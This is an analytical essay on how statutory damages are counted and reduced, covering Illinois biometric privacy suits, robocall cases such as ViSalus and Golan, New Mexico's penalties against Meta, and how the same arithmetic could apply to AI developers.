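The decision binds federal trial courts in the Seventh Circuit. State judges remain free to disagree, and the Illinois Supreme Court could still decide the question differently. No Illinois appellate court had ruled on it before the Seventh Circuit did, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. *Clay* may also send some of the older suits to state court, because federal courts hear many claims of this kind only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The claim in *Gregg* fell below that threshold when the judge first limited the worker to one recovery. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) expected *Clay* to bring settlements down.

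Reducing damages for past scans cannot change how much care companies took when they made them, but it may affect how much care companies take in future. A company that has seen a legislature and a court reduce a ruinous liability after the fact has reason to expect the same treatment next time, and so to take the threat of liability less seriously.

Even after the amendment, a company with many customers can face very large damages. The Seventh Circuit recently refused to hear Apple's appeal against certification of a class action over face scans in the iPhone's photo software. The suit could cost Apple up to $32.5 billion, according to Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*. That total equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, about half the population of Illinois.

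### Clearview and the share of future value

Apple could pay a bill of that size, but Clearview AI, a start-up that sells face recognition to the police, could not have paid a hundredth of it. Clearview copied billions of photographs from the internet, computed a numerical template of each face, and built a search engine that finds other pictures of a person from a single photo. It did not ask the people in the photographs for consent. In early 2024 the company was worth around $225 million, enough to pay $5,000 each to 45,000 Illinois residents. The state has more than 12 million residents, so Clearview was unlikely to be able to pay whether a court counted people or pictures.

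The lawyers for the class negotiated an unusual settlement. Clearview would give the victims a 23% stake in its value, then worth about $52 million, which they could turn into cash if the company was sold or listed on the stock market. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025.

A stake in the company has one advantage over an ordinary award. A young company may be judgment-proof because its present assets are a small part of what its owners hope to gain. A stake gives victims a share of those future gains too, without forcing the company to close. But the victims would have collected more if Clearview had sold more searches of their faces. The stake was also the same size however many people were in the database, so adding people would have cost the owners nothing extra.

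The Seventh Circuit vacated the settlement in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges objected that nobody representing the nationwide class had agreed to a deal with such "meager" benefits. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that the judges also thought the deal was built largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a big payment later. When there is too little money for everyone, people with strong claims under Illinois law and people in states with weaker laws have different interests in how it is divided.

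### Whether companies changed what they did

The Act seems to have had little effect for several years after 2008. Beecher Local dates the wave of lawsuits from 2015, and White Castle allegedly waited until 2018 to ask for consent, though asking would have cost it almost nothing. Deterrence theory predicts this for a law that few victims use.

Companies became more careful once people began to sue. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over its photo-tagging feature, and in November 2021 it announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It was also under pressure from regulators and the public, so the lawsuit was only part of the reason. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the dog recognizes faces. Companies can also reduce their liability under the Act by changing a product's design. In *Barnett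 v. Apple*, a court held that Apple did not possess the fingerprint and face data that people used to unlock their devices, because the data stayed on those devices and Apple did not control it (summarized in Illinois General Assembly, *2023 Case Report*, 2023).

Clearview changed its practices most clearly after a lawsuit in which it paid no damages to a class. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had sued under the same Act, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. The agreement protected people far outside Illinois, which supports McKenna and Hartzog's argument for injunctions.

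It is harder to say whether withdrawn products are a success. Charfoos and colleagues suggest that businesses that left Illinois or kept products out of it may now return, but they give no figures. If customers would gladly have signed a consent form for a robot dog, the law has kept the product from them without protecting anyone. Business groups told the Illinois Supreme Court that in more than 1,700 cases filed since 2019, no plaintiff had alleged a data breach or identity theft. Overstreet took this as a sign that the damages were out of proportion. It could also mean that the Act was preventing such harm, as the legislature intended, and a count of lawsuits cannot show which explanation is right. A better test would compare consent forms and data handling at similar employers in Illinois and a neighboring state.

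The timing gives little reason to think that the threat of $17 billion from counting scans produced compliance that a threat of $9.5 million would not have. White Castle's consent form and Facebook's shutdown both came before the Cothron ruling, when nobody knew whether courts would count scans or people. The per-scan rule then lasted only 18 months for new lawsuits.

### Fifty scans in the standard example

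Suppose the AI system in the standard example processes each of the 10 million people 50 times, and each person still loses $20 in total. Here are the damages under three ways of counting.

| Unit of violation | Violations | Bill at $1,000 each | Sum per violation that would equal the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each time the system processes someone | 500 million | $500 billion | $0.40 |
| Each person | 10 million | $10 billion | $20 |
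| The decision to use the system | 1 | $1,000 | $200 million |

Any of these units could produce the right total if the legislature set the amount per unit accordingly. Illinois set $1,000 without making the unit clear, and the amendment then cut total damages by 98% without changing that amount. Since the firm cannot pay more than $2 billion in either case, the amendment affects its decision only by changing the chance that a court will impose an award and the price of a settlement.

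Skipping the $60 million fix would save the firm money only if it expected to settle for less than $6 per person. White Castle and BNSF paid $1,000 or more per person, which they could afford because their classes were small. At that rate, this firm would pay the full $10 billion. It would more realistically offer a stake in itself, as Clearview did. A 23% stake in a firm worth $2 billion would be worth $460 million, more than twice the harm. The fix would then be worth buying if the chance of having to give up the stake was above 13%.

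Awarding damages per person works well when the harm happens once, as the dissenters in Cothron believed it does when a company collects a fingerprint, but not when every repetition does new damage. If a billing system wrongly takes $20 from the same 10 million customers every month for 50 months, each customer loses $1,000. A single recovery of $1,000 only replaces that loss and adds nothing to account for victims who never sue. Worse, a firm that notices the error after the first month doesn't reduce its statutory damages by correcting it.

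Damages of $1,000 per charge would not give the firm a reason to stop either. It would owe its entire $2 billion after 2 million charges, when it had reached only a fifth of its customers in the first month, and it could not pay for any charges after that. At $20 per charge, damages would equal the harm, and each further month would cost the firm another $200 million until its money ran out after ten months.

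## Robocalls and the constitutional limit on total damages

The federal robocall law sets minimum damages for each call and no maximum for the total, so judges can't award less than the full sum, although they probably can under the Illinois biometric law. To reduce a billion-dollar total, a judge has to hold that the Constitution forbids an award that large.

### At least $500 a call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has agreed beforehand. For each unlawful call, the recipient can recover her actual loss or $500, whichever is greater. The judge may triple the sum if the caller broke the law knowingly, but cannot award less than $500 per call even if the caller made an honest mistake.

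The Act covers AI voices, at least for now. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2024), which regulates American telephone services, unanimously declared that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. A caller cannot avoid the Act's restrictions by having a live agent operate the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). A company whose AI agent phones a million people without their consent therefore owes at least $500 million.

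That ruling has since become less secure. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* explains that in June 2025 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that trial courts may reject the FCC's reading of a statute. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) predicts challenges to the AI ruling, because a court might doubt that a voice generated from a real person's voice is "artificial". The FCC may also loosen the rules itself. Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was considering a waiver that would let political groups use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to cellphones. Two years earlier, thousands of New Hampshire voters heard an AI imitation of President Joe Biden suggesting that they skip the primary.

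### The test from 1919

The constitutional test comes from a dispute over train fares, *St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Williams*. The railway had charged each of two passengers 66 cents more than Arkansas law allowed. State law set a penalty of $50 to $300 for each overcharge, and each passenger won $75, about 114 times her loss.

The Supreme Court upheld the awards. It held that a sum fixed by statute violates due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary loss of property, only if it is so severe and oppressive that it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". Judges also had to consider the "numberless opportunities for committing the offense". A railway sells many tickets, and few passengers will sue over 66 cents. The formula that divides the harm by the chance of having to pay would set the award at about $75 if one in 114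 overcharged passengers sued.

The Court did not need to say whether its test applied only to each violation or also to the total, because only $75 per passenger was at stake. More than a century later, a company's liability for $925 million depended on the answer.

### ViSalus and its 1,850,440 calls

ViSalus sold weight-loss products through a network of customers and promoters. Between 2012 and 2015 it phoned people who had left the network to offer them discounts if they came back. By 2015 its phone system could place tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button, as the Ninth Circuit recounts in *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc.* (2022). Lori Wakefield, who had quit two years earlier, received several prerecorded messages at home that April. She sued on behalf of everyone in the same position, and in 2019 a jury found that ViSalus had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls. Damages of $500 per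 call came to $925,220,000.

Many of the people ViSalus called had given it their phone numbers. But an FCC rule in force since October 2013 required a signed form that specifically mentioned automated or prerecorded calls, and ViSalus had no such forms. The FCC had excused nine other companies from the rule for past calls, and it excused ViSalus too, nearly two months after the verdict. By then ViSalus had given up any defense based on consent, and the courts refused to take the FCC's waiver into account.

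In *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc.*, ViSalus asked the trial judge, Michael Simon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, to reduce the damages to at most $1 per call. He refused in August 2020. In his view, *Williams* had tested the penalty for a single violation, and courts had repeatedly found $500 for one call acceptable. He reasoned that a lawful penalty could not become unlawful because the defendant had incurred it nearly two million times, since the worst offenders would then gain immunity by continuing to break the law. He quoted an appeals court's remark that such a defendant "can't complain about the consequences of its own extensive misconduct". He also pointed out that Congress had capped class damages in consumer credit law but not in the robocall law.

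The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in October 2022. It held that *Williams* requires damages to be proportionate to the offense and to the goals of the statute, and that a total can fail this test even if the amount for each violation passes. A fixed sum per violation combines compensation, deterrence and punishment. When a court multiplies that sum by two million, the total may far exceed what compensation and deterrence require, so that most of it is punishment.

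The judges drew on an observation from an earlier case, *Parker v. Time Warner*, that statutory damages and class actions both exist partly to encourage people to sue. A court that combines them may be giving the same encouragement twice. This resembles the economic argument that a multiplier for missing plaintiffs makes no sense once nearly all plaintiffs are in the case. It also answers Simon's objection about immunity. A judge who accepts this reasoning can cut the award because the defendant has lost its usual chance of escaping most claims, without treating the two-millionth call as harmless.

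Automation can be a reason to allow large total damages or to limit them. In 1919 the Supreme Court treated easy repetition as a reason to allow heavy penalties, while the Ninth Circuit worried that a company can now incur vast damages by pressing a button. Both reasons apply to an AI calling system.

The Ninth Circuit did not reduce the award itself. It told Simon to consider seven factors:

- the amount for each plaintiff
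- the total
- the nature and persistence of the violations
- how far the defendant was to blame
- awards in similar cases
- whether the violations were substantive or technical
- the other circumstances of the case

The list does not include the chance that the defendant would have escaped liability, although a judge could consider it under the statute's goal of deterrence. The court also said that a total would "only very rarely" be unconstitutional if the amount for each violation was constitutional.

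The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits to Congress's Statutory Damages Authority* (2022) describes the Ninth Circuit as the second appeals court to find that total damages under the robocall law may be unconstitutional. Other courts have suggested that only the amount per violation matters to whether damages are constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Ninth Circuit case in 2023, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

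### A ruling that avoided the question

When the case came back to him, Simon postponed the constitutional question. In February 2024 he ordered that class members first be given the chance to claim their money, according to *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* (Klotz, 2024). He thought that if 15% or less of the class filed claims, as is typical, there would probably be no constitutional problem, and he might return some or all of the unclaimed money to ViSalus. Courts should not rule on a constitutional question until they have to, and the claims process might make a ruling unnecessary.

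Fifteen percent of the award is about $139 million. Klotz, a lawyer at a firm that represents companies, complains that Simon never explained why that sum would be acceptable when $925 million might not be. Klotz wants judges to settle the issue early so that defendants know what they owe, and he thinks judges should draw more on the Supreme Court's rules on punitive damages.

One advantage of a claims process over cutting every payment is that each person who files a claim gets the full $500. The total falls because other people don't file. But this means the total again depends on how many victims act, which is the problem the class action had solved. If unclaimed money goes back to the defendant, the defendant also gains whenever a class member throws away the notice.

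ViSalus may never pay anything like $139 million, and it probably did not have much of the money at stake in the long argument over the constitutional limit. In 2020 it was already arguing that the award should be reduced because it could not pay. By July 2025 it was in the small-business version of Chapter 11, the American bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Miscellaneous Docket* (2025) lists a request from Wakefield to move the case to Chapter 7, under which a trustee would sell the company's assets to pay its creditors. The court's *Miscellaneous Docket* (2026) shows that ViSalus was seeking approval of a second amended plan in March 2026, nearly eleven years after the calls to Wakefield.

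### Ten dollars a call

*Golan v. FreeEats* concerned 3,242,493 calls that the marketing company ccAdvertising made in about a week to promote a film. The minimum damages were $1,621,246,500, according to the law firm Severson. The trial judge found this obviously unreasonable and reduced it to $10 per call, or about $32.4 million. Mintz's *TCPA Class Action Update* (2019) reports that the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering part of the Midwest, upheld the 98% cut in July 2019.

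According to the National Law Review, the appeals court accepted that nothing in the Act itself allows an award below $500 per call, but it called $1.6 billion "a shockingly large amount" for what the company had done. The company had plausibly believed that its calls were legal, because the people it phoned had agreed to earlier calls about religious liberty, a theme of the film. Only about 7% of the calls reached the question that mentioned the film. These are good reasons to award less than $500 per call, but they don't explain why the award should be $10 rather than $5 or $50.

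Simon had reviewed other reductions before refusing to make one. In *Texas v. American Blastfax*, a case about junk faxes, the judge cut the damages by more than 99.98%. In *Maryland v. Universal Elections*, the state lowered its own demand from $100 million to $10 million, and the judge then reduced it to $1 million. Simon found no method in these decisions or in *Golan*. In a government case against the satellite television company Dish Network, the judge did use a method, reducing $8.1 billion to $280 million based on a share of the company's after-tax profits. The Seventh Circuit rejected that method and told the judge to start from the harm the calls had done.

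Starting from the harm is the most promising of these approaches, but someone has to measure the harm. In *Perez v. Rash Curtis*, which involved 534,698 unlawful calls, the defendant had not measured it, and the judge left the full $267 million in damages in place. Even a good measurement would not account for the callers who never have to pay damages.

Defenders of judicial discretion over the sum usually argue, fairly, that the same law covers very different conduct and that Congress cannot describe every case in advance. The $500 minimum applies both to a film promoter who misjudges what people have agreed to and to a swindler who clones a relative's voice to demand money, and no single sum fits both. But the cuts judges have made do not follow the gravity of the conduct. The company in *Blastfax* broke the law willfully and received the deepest cut. The callers in *Universal Elections*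 told Democratic voters on election day that they could relax because their side had already won. They paid 1% of the original sum, while the film promoters, who thought they were within the law, paid 2%.

Congress could give judges discretion over damages, with more guidance on how to use it. The Congressional Research Service points to the Copyright Act, which sets a range of $750 to $30,000, and to the law on debt collection, which tells judges to consider how often and how deliberately the defendant broke the rules. With a range, a judge could order a careless defendant to pay less than a malicious one without declaring the award unconstitutional.

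### What a late cut does to deterrence

The power to reduce damages helps victims most early in a case, because a judge who knows that an excessive total can be reduced after trial has less reason to refuse a class action at the start. Frankel saw no such option when he refused the class action against Chemical Bank. In *Bateman*, which stopped trial courts from refusing class actions in receipt cases because the total damages might be excessive, the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether the total could be reduced after the verdict.

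But a company can wait years to learn what it owes. ccAdvertising made its calls in 2012 and learned in 2019 that it owed $10 for each. A company deciding today whether to check its consent records cannot know whether a violation will cost it $500, $10 or a few cents. If it is sued, it also has to negotiate under the threat of the full sum until a judge decides, which gives it a strong reason to settle.

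Whether this uncertainty weakens deterrence depends on the cost of the precaution. Collecting a consent form costs so little that a company should do it even if it expects to pay only $10 per call. Uncertainty matters more for expensive precautions, and for companies deciding whether to offer a useful calling service. Some of them will spend too much on precautions, or stay out of the market, to avoid paying $500 per call. Others will bet that a court will reduce the damages.

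### Appeals courts since 2024

Recent appellate decisions have done little to settle how large a total award the Constitution allows. In *Montera v. Premier Nutrition*, a false advertising case about a drink for joint pain, the plaintiffs sought $91 million and the trial judge awarded $8.3 million. The Ninth Circuit sent the award back in 2024 for review under the *ViSalus* factors, as Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages* (2024) reports. The court gave no opinion on whether the amount was reasonable.

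Other rulings, from 2026, reduce liability before a court reaches the constitutional question. In February the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Bradford* that the robocall law does not require written consent for telemarketing calls, regardless of the FCC's rules (Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*, 2026). The ViSalus class consisted of people for whom the company had no record of written consent. If the same reading had applied there and ViSalus had raised the defense in time, many of the 1,850,440 violations might not have counted. A change in what counts as consent can affect the liability of a company making automated calls more than a change in the $500 awarded per violation.

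Skadden's *The Class Action Chronicle* (2026) describes *Healy*, an appeals decision that requires all class members who want damages, including those not named in the lawsuit, to show at trial that they suffered a real injury. They cannot wait to do so in a later claims process. Showing injury is easy when everyone received the same unwanted call, but harder when an AI system's error hurt some people and not others.

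In September the Ninth Circuit overturned a $140 million class verdict against the internet provider CenturyLink for pulling customers' credit reports. Law360's *9th Circ. Wipes Out $140M Class Verdict Against CenturyLink* reports that the company's reasonable interpretation of the credit reporting law protected it from liability for willful violations. The people who made the film calls in *Golan* had also plausibly thought they were obeying the law, but they still owed $32.4 million because the robocall law awards the $500 whether or not a violation is willful.

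### The standard example after a judge's cut

In the standard example, the minimum damages are $10 billion and the firm has $2 billion. The table applies each judge's treatment to those damages. The last column shows how likely the firm must be to lose the case before the $60 million fix is worth buying.

| What the judge does | Share of the $10 billion left | Firm pays | Chance of losing that justifies the fix |
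|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to cut, as Simon did in 2020 | 100% | $2 billion, all it has | 3% |
| Pays only claimants, and 15% claim | 15% | $1.5 billion | 4% |
| Cuts as the trial judge in *Dish Network* did | 3.5% | About $346 million | 17% |
| Cuts as in *Golan* | 2% | $200 million | 30% |
| Cuts as in *Universal Elections* | 1% | $100 million | 60% |
| Cuts as in *Blastfax* | Under 0.02% | Under $2 million | None is high enough |

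A firm that doesn't know which judge it will get has to average over the possible rulings. Suppose it treats the refusal and each of the four cuts as equally likely, and leaves out the claims process. Its average payment if it loses is about $530 million, so the fix is worth buying if the chance of losing is above about 11%. If the firm knows that the judge will make one of the four cuts, the average falls to about $162 million and the threshold rises to 37%. Most of the deterrence in this example comes from the possibility that the judge will leave the award alone.

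*Golan*'s 2% reduces the $10 billion in the example to $200 million, which equals the harm done only because 2% of the $1,000 minimum is $20, the amount each victim lost. The same cut would leave an award of ten times the harm if each victim had lost $2, and a tenth of the harm if each had lost $200. A judge could also follow *Golan* by awarding $10 per violation instead of 2% of the minimum, and the firm would then pay $100 million. Even the $200 million award is too small if the firm had a good chance of never paying it. If only one such case in four succeeds, the firm expects to pay $50 million and saves $10 million by leaving the system as it is.

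## New Mexico's $25 billion penalty against Meta

A judge needs a constitutional reason to award less than $500 for a robocall. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act gives judges more freedom, because it allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation and sets no minimum. In October 2026, a judge in Santa Fe used that freedom to cut Meta's penalty from $219.5 billion to $25 billion.

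The state was the plaintiff. An attorney general can sue over every violation in the state at once, without class certification and without finding a victim who wants to sue. Under the state constitution, the money goes to school construction and other public building projects. Facebook's users get none of it, although they can still bring their own claims.

### From 26 statements to 43.9 million violations

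The case grew out of a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The firm obtained data that a personality quiz had collected from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles. New Mexico sued in 2021 and went to trial in September 2026, after nearly all the other states had settled.

The trial covered much more than the quiz. Jurors examined public statements by Mark Zuckerberg and other executives on five subjects: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and the investigation that the company promised after the scandal (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). Facebook had said, for example, that it would tell users when an app misused their data. According to the judge's order, it notified the users of two apps out of thousands (Hendricks, 2026, *'No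 corporation is too powerful'*).

The jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading. EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026) explains that the jury could count a separate violation for each New Mexican whom Facebook could reasonably have expected a statement to reach. The state did not have to show that anyone had seen the statement or relied on it. New Mexico had 2.1 million residents and 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020, so one statement could result in up to 2.1 million violations. The 26 statements resulted in 43,899,720 violations, or about 1.7 million each. Statements about the promised investigation accounted for more than 18.1 million of the violations.

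The jury also found that Meta had broken the Act's ban on unconscionable practices, meaning practices that take advantage of people's lack of knowledge to a grossly unfair degree. It found only five violations of this ban, one for each subject, which come to $25,000 at $5,000 each. Much the same conduct amounted to 43.9 million violations of another provision.

### How the judge reached $25 billion

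Both sides proposed sums far below the maximum. At a hearing on October 1, the state's lawyer, Randi McGinn, conceded that a penalty of $5,000 for every violation would deny Meta due process. She asked for $35 billion to $40 billion (Novak Jones, 2026, *New Mexico wants Meta to pay up to $40 billion in penalties*) and argued that Meta would change only if the penalty moved its share price. Meta suggested $345 million to $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*.

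Judge Francis Mathew signed the judgment on October 21. He first decided that the violations deserved the full $5,000. *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico Cambridge Analytica* (Vanian, 2026) quotes his reasons: the number of willful violations, how long they went on, the range of subjects, senior leaders' part in them, the size of the audiences, and the intentional and systematic nature of the misstatements. The order also describes a private email in which Zuckerberg wanted users to have a chance to change their privacy settings but did not want the company to encourage it.

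The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) gives the court's calculation as $219,498,600,000. That is exactly $5,000 for each deceptive-practice violation and excludes the five unconscionable practices. Mathew then reduced the sum to $25 billion, 11.4% of the maximum, or about $570 per violation.

In some of his reasons for the $5,000, he counted the same facts twice. He multiplied the $5,000 by 43.9 million, a figure that already reflected the number of violations and the size of the audiences. If those facts also raise the amount for each violation, a company that reaches twice as many people can owe more than twice as much. Ohm would welcome that result for the largest platforms, but justifying it requires a separate argument for why the harm grows faster than the audience.

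The same reasons do not explain the reduction, since they would support $40 billion as easily as $25 billion. McGinn's concession about due process shows only that the total had to be well below $219.5 billion. For a rough check, we can use the formula from deterrence theory with the company's gain in place of the harm. If Facebook earned $200 a year from each of 1.4 million New Mexicans, a generous guess for most of the period, its revenue in the state over eleven years would be about $3 billion. A $25 billion penalty would then be right if Meta had expected to lose all that revenue without the misleading statements and had about a one-in-eight chance of being caught. But Facebook would have earned much of that revenue anyway.

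McGinn's test was whether the penalty moved the share price. Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Investors may have been relieved, because they had known for three weeks that the state wanted at least $35 billion. They may also have expected an appeals court to cut the penalty, and Meta was due to report earnings that afternoon. A one-day price change does not show which of these factors mattered, but it gives no sign that the market treated the judgment as a $25 billion loss.

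Reports of what Meta paid the other states differ widely. Hendricks gives $459 million for 46 states and two territories, while ABC News gives $18 billion for 48 states. Across roughly 315 million people, that is about $1.50 or $57 per person, compared with about $11,900 per resident for New Mexico's penalty. New Mexicans did not suffer hundreds of times as much harm as Arizonans, so most of the difference must come from the decision to go to trial. When Meta's lawyers objected to the state's figure, Mathew told them parties who go to trial "roll the dice".

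### What Meta can argue on appeal

Meta told ABC News on the day of the judgment that it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection*, 2026). Attorney General Raúl Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years. Mathew put off deciding whether to order changes at the company, including the independent monitor the state wants.

Peter Ormerod, a law professor, said the judgment's most vulnerable point is that the jury counted violations without proof that a particular person saw a statement or was harmed by relying on it (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

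Counting the expected audience can reasonably be defended, because a company decides what to say before it knows who will read it, and its managers can take the expected audience into account. The state also avoids having to find people who remember a statement from 2010. But the amount per violation should then be lower, because many of the people counted never saw the statement. Suppose one resident in twenty saw it and one in ten of those acted on it. There would then be 200 violations for each person who acted on it, and at $570 per violation, the penalty would be $114,000 for each of those people.

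Meta also argues that the Act does not protect people who were not using Facebook. If it wins on that point, each statement can count at most 1.4 million times, the number of users in 2020. The total would fall by at least 17%, to 36.4 million or less.

A more damaging objection is that the penalty counts the same users more than once. "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" asked Eric Goldman, another law professor whom Knauth and Novak Jones interviewed. If the answer is once, there are at most 2.1 million violations, and even at the full $5,000 each, the penalty could not exceed $10.5 billion, less than half of the $25 billion. But the 26 statements covered five subjects over eleven years, and a user who had stopped believing Facebook about privacy might still have believed it about hate speech.

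Meta also has constitutional arguments. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court has applied that ban to the states since 2019. The ban covers only payments to a government, so it did not help ViSalus, which owed its $925 million to the people it had called. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government wanted to keep all of the $357,144 that a traveler had tried to take out of the country without reporting it. The Court held that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense. It refused to let the government take the full amount, partly because the money was lawful and the failure to report it had done little harm.

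Meta can use that reasoning because it contends that the state never proved the statements misled or harmed anyone. The state can answer that courts usually respect the penalties a legislature has chosen, and that Mathew imposed about a ninth of what the Act allows. That answer is weaker than it looks because, although New Mexico's legislators chose $5,000 for a violation, there is no reason to think they imagined one sentence counting as two million violations. Meta can also invoke due process, as the railway did in *Williams*.

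Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, has called the lawsuit a "tax on speech". The company said in a brief that a $40 billion penalty would make legitimate businesses leave New Mexico "in droves", according to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026). Free speech law gives little protection to companies that deceive their customers about a product, but counting violations by statement makes it expensive for a company to say anything that a jury may later find misleading.

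Interest makes a long appeal expensive. At 15% a year, the penalty grows by $3.75 billion annually, or about $10.3 million a day, and would reach $40 billion after four years. If the court instead cut the penalty to the $3.45 billion Meta proposed, with interest on that sum, Meta would owe about $5.5 billion after four years. If those were the only two possible outcomes and Meta could earn nothing on the money in the meantime, an appeal would be worth making only if the chance of the cut were above 44%. If Meta could earn 10% a year, the threshold would be about 15%. The interest makes delay less attractive than it was for many of the companies in the robocall cases, but it would still do little to deter a company with a good argument.

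### Other ways to count

Statutes often set a penalty "per violation" without defining the term. The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, has studied how to count violations in privacy law. The options include counting each failure by the company, each legal provision broken, each consumer affected, each item of data or each day. The table applies these and some other units to the New Mexico case, at $5,000 per violation.

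| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The company's failure as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each provision broken | 2 | $10,000 |
| Each misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| Each day from the first statement to the last | About 4,100 | $20.5 million |
| Each resident whose data Cambridge Analytica may have obtained | 350,000 | $1.75 billion |
| Each active Facebook user | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
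| Each resident | 2.1 million | $10.5 billion |
| Each item of data, assuming ten for each of the 350,000 | 3.5 million | $17.5 billion |
| Each statement, for each person it could be expected to reach | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

Each unit gives the company a different reason to change. Under a daily penalty, it saves money by correcting a false statement quickly, but deceiving a large audience costs no more than deceiving a small one. A penalty per consumer rises with the size of the audience, but not when the company repeats a statement to the same people. Under the jury's method, the penalty rises with both audience size and repetition, but it is the same whether Facebook withdrew a statement the next morning or left it uncorrected for ten years.

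Most of the units in the table are too small or too large for a limit of $5,000 per violation. Torrez complains that the legislature has not adjusted that limit for inflation in more than 50 years, and he wants it rewritten. Prices have risen nearly sixfold since 1976, so an adjusted limit would be about $29,000, and the maximum penalty in this case would be close to $1.3 trillion. A higher limit would help in a case with a few hundred violations, but here it would only have made Mathew's reduction larger. Defining what counts as one violation would do more to make penalties predictable.

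### The jury that chose a smaller number

Another New Mexico jury had faced the same question six months earlier. The state had accused Meta of deceiving parents about the safety of Facebook and Instagram, and in March 2026 jurors found that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The state asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico*. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, that would have required at least 400,000 violations. The jurors compromised on 75,000 violations and applied the maximum to each, for a penalty of $375 million.

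These jurors controlled the total because they set both the count and the amount. In the privacy case, the jury set only the count and left the amount to Mathew. Jurors who decide the whole penalty can reduce it by finding fewer violations, much as Old Bailey juries avoided a death sentence by acquitting. Jurors who decide only the count have less reason to hold back. This difference may help explain why the privacy total was almost 600 times the other before Mathew cut it, but the cases can't show how much it mattered because their conduct and evidence also differed.

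In August, after a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to abate the harm, or reduce its continuing effects. This amount did not depend on counting violations. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that $420 million is for treatment services for young people, and the rest is for prevention, screening and other costs over five years. The judge also ordered changes to both platforms, which the court will supervise for five years, according to the state's announcement, *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*.

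The court can measure the cost of treatment. If $567 million were the full harm, the combined $942 million would be the right deterrent for a company that had expected a 60% chance of having to pay. The true harm is probably larger, since treatment does not undo what happened to a child and no program reaches everyone who needs it. Even so, the two parts of the award are similar in size, and a judge can explain where most of the money goes.

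The $942 million is also a small sum for Meta, whose annual profit was about $60 billion in 2025. It equals less than six days of that profit, while the $25 billion equals about five months. After the September verdict, Ormerod doubted that even the privacy case would penalize the company meaningfully, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for over 43 million violations* (2026). He spoke before the judge set the penalty, but his point still holds if an appeals court reduces it to near Meta's own figure.

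### The same arithmetic for AI developers

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the complaints allege ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

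A claim that a company misdescribed its product's safety resembles the claims against Meta, and state consumer protection laws commonly set a penalty per violation. In a state of 5 million people with New Mexico's law and way of counting violations, one misleading sentence about safety that reached everyone would carry a maximum penalty of $25 billion. If a court counted the sentence as a single violation, the maximum would be $5,000. Each state has its own statute and case law on what counts as a violation, so the same sentence could carry very different penalties in different states.

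Chatbots also produce statements of their own. If a chatbot gives a million customers the same false answer about a refund, the company may have logs of exactly who received it and when. The state could then prove that people saw the statement, which would remove the main weakness in New Mexico's count. The state would still have to account for customers who asked twice, and a court would have to decide whether two differently worded answers with the same mistake are one deception or two.

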